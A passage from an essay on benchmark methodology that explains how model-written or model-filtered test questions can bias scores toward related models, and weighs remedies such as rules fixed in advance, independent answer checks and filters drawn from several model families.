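A model probably influences a test more when it writes the questions than when it only filters them. *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-generated Translation Benchmarks* (2025) found that translation tests written by a model tend to favour that model, partly because the texts it writes are too alike. The bias grows if the model also grades the translations. However, *ATAD* (2026), a benchmark in which models write and check problems about anomalies in a text, reported a family-advantage index close to zero. The results may differ because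 a text has many acceptable translations, while an anomaly problem usually has one right answer. An index near zero can also result from advantages for some model families cancelling out disadvantages for others.

### Remedies and their limits

A developer can choose the rule for removing questions before seeing any scores, which prevents a choice that happens to favour its own model. The rule should also apply to questions that models pass. If OpenAI had deleted the flawed tasks it found in SWE-bench Verified, it would have removed only tasks that o3 often failed, and the scores of models with similar failures would have risen the most.

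Checking only failures also leaves undeserved passes in the score. Dan and colleagues describe a separate repair of SWE-bench Pro that blocked access to leaked solutions. For one model, 186 passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. A rule chosen in advance can still be biased. In the 1,000-question example, the scores would have been the same if the developer had announced either rule before testing A and B.

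A better safeguard is to check the answer key with evidence that doesn't depend on the tested models, such as having an engineer solve the revised task without seeing the solution. But this evidence is hard to get for some subjects. The 689 unsettled questions in HLE include cases where experts disagreed or where nobody available had the right knowledge. Dropping them would tilt the test towards subjects with answers that are easy to check.

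Bowman would have developers decide which skills matter, hire careful people to write a representative sample of questions, and check every one. They would not select questions because a model fails them. The test can be small, which Bowman considers safer than it used to be because tuning a model's training settings now matters much less. But it takes longer to build and may contain many questions that are easy for current models.

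If a developer filters the test, reporting scores on both the full and the cleaned set shows how much the filter changes the results. In the example, readers would see that A and B are tied on the full test and 6.25 points apart on the cleaned one. They still couldn't tell whether the filter had removed faulty questions or sound ones that A tends to get wrong, so someone needs to inspect a random sample of the removed questions. HLE has no full set to report on, because its questions were screened before they entered the benchmark.

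Using filters from several model families reduces the influence of any one of them. Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude and GPT models audited the SWE-Gym training tasks, both families upheld 963 of the 1,091 error verdicts. The other 128 depend on the choice of auditor. Dan and colleagues used a similar rule to select 51 hard tasks from the second version of SWE-bench Pro, requiring that at least two of five model families fail each task.

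That rule can still distort a comparison. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 51 hard tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30. On the other 591 tasks, Astra failed about 15 and Gemini about 12. Gemini may be weaker on hard tasks, but the rule also counts failures that a model shares with another family and leaves out failures unique to it. Phang and colleagues note that combining filters costs more and doesn't solve the problem of doubtful labels, because all their filters favoured items on which people disagreed.

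Using several filters can also leave some models at a disadvantage. Suppose the developer in the example adds a second filter, related to B, that also fails 200 questions. B fails 150 of these and A fails 100. Averaged over the two cleaned tests, A and B are tied again at 78.1%, still above their true accuracy of 70%. Suppose a third model, C, is also 70% accurate but is related to neither filter, and fails 100 of the 200 questions each filter fails. C scores 75% on both tests and appears to be 3 points worse than A and B. Smaller developers' models rarely serve as filters, so they would often be in C's position.
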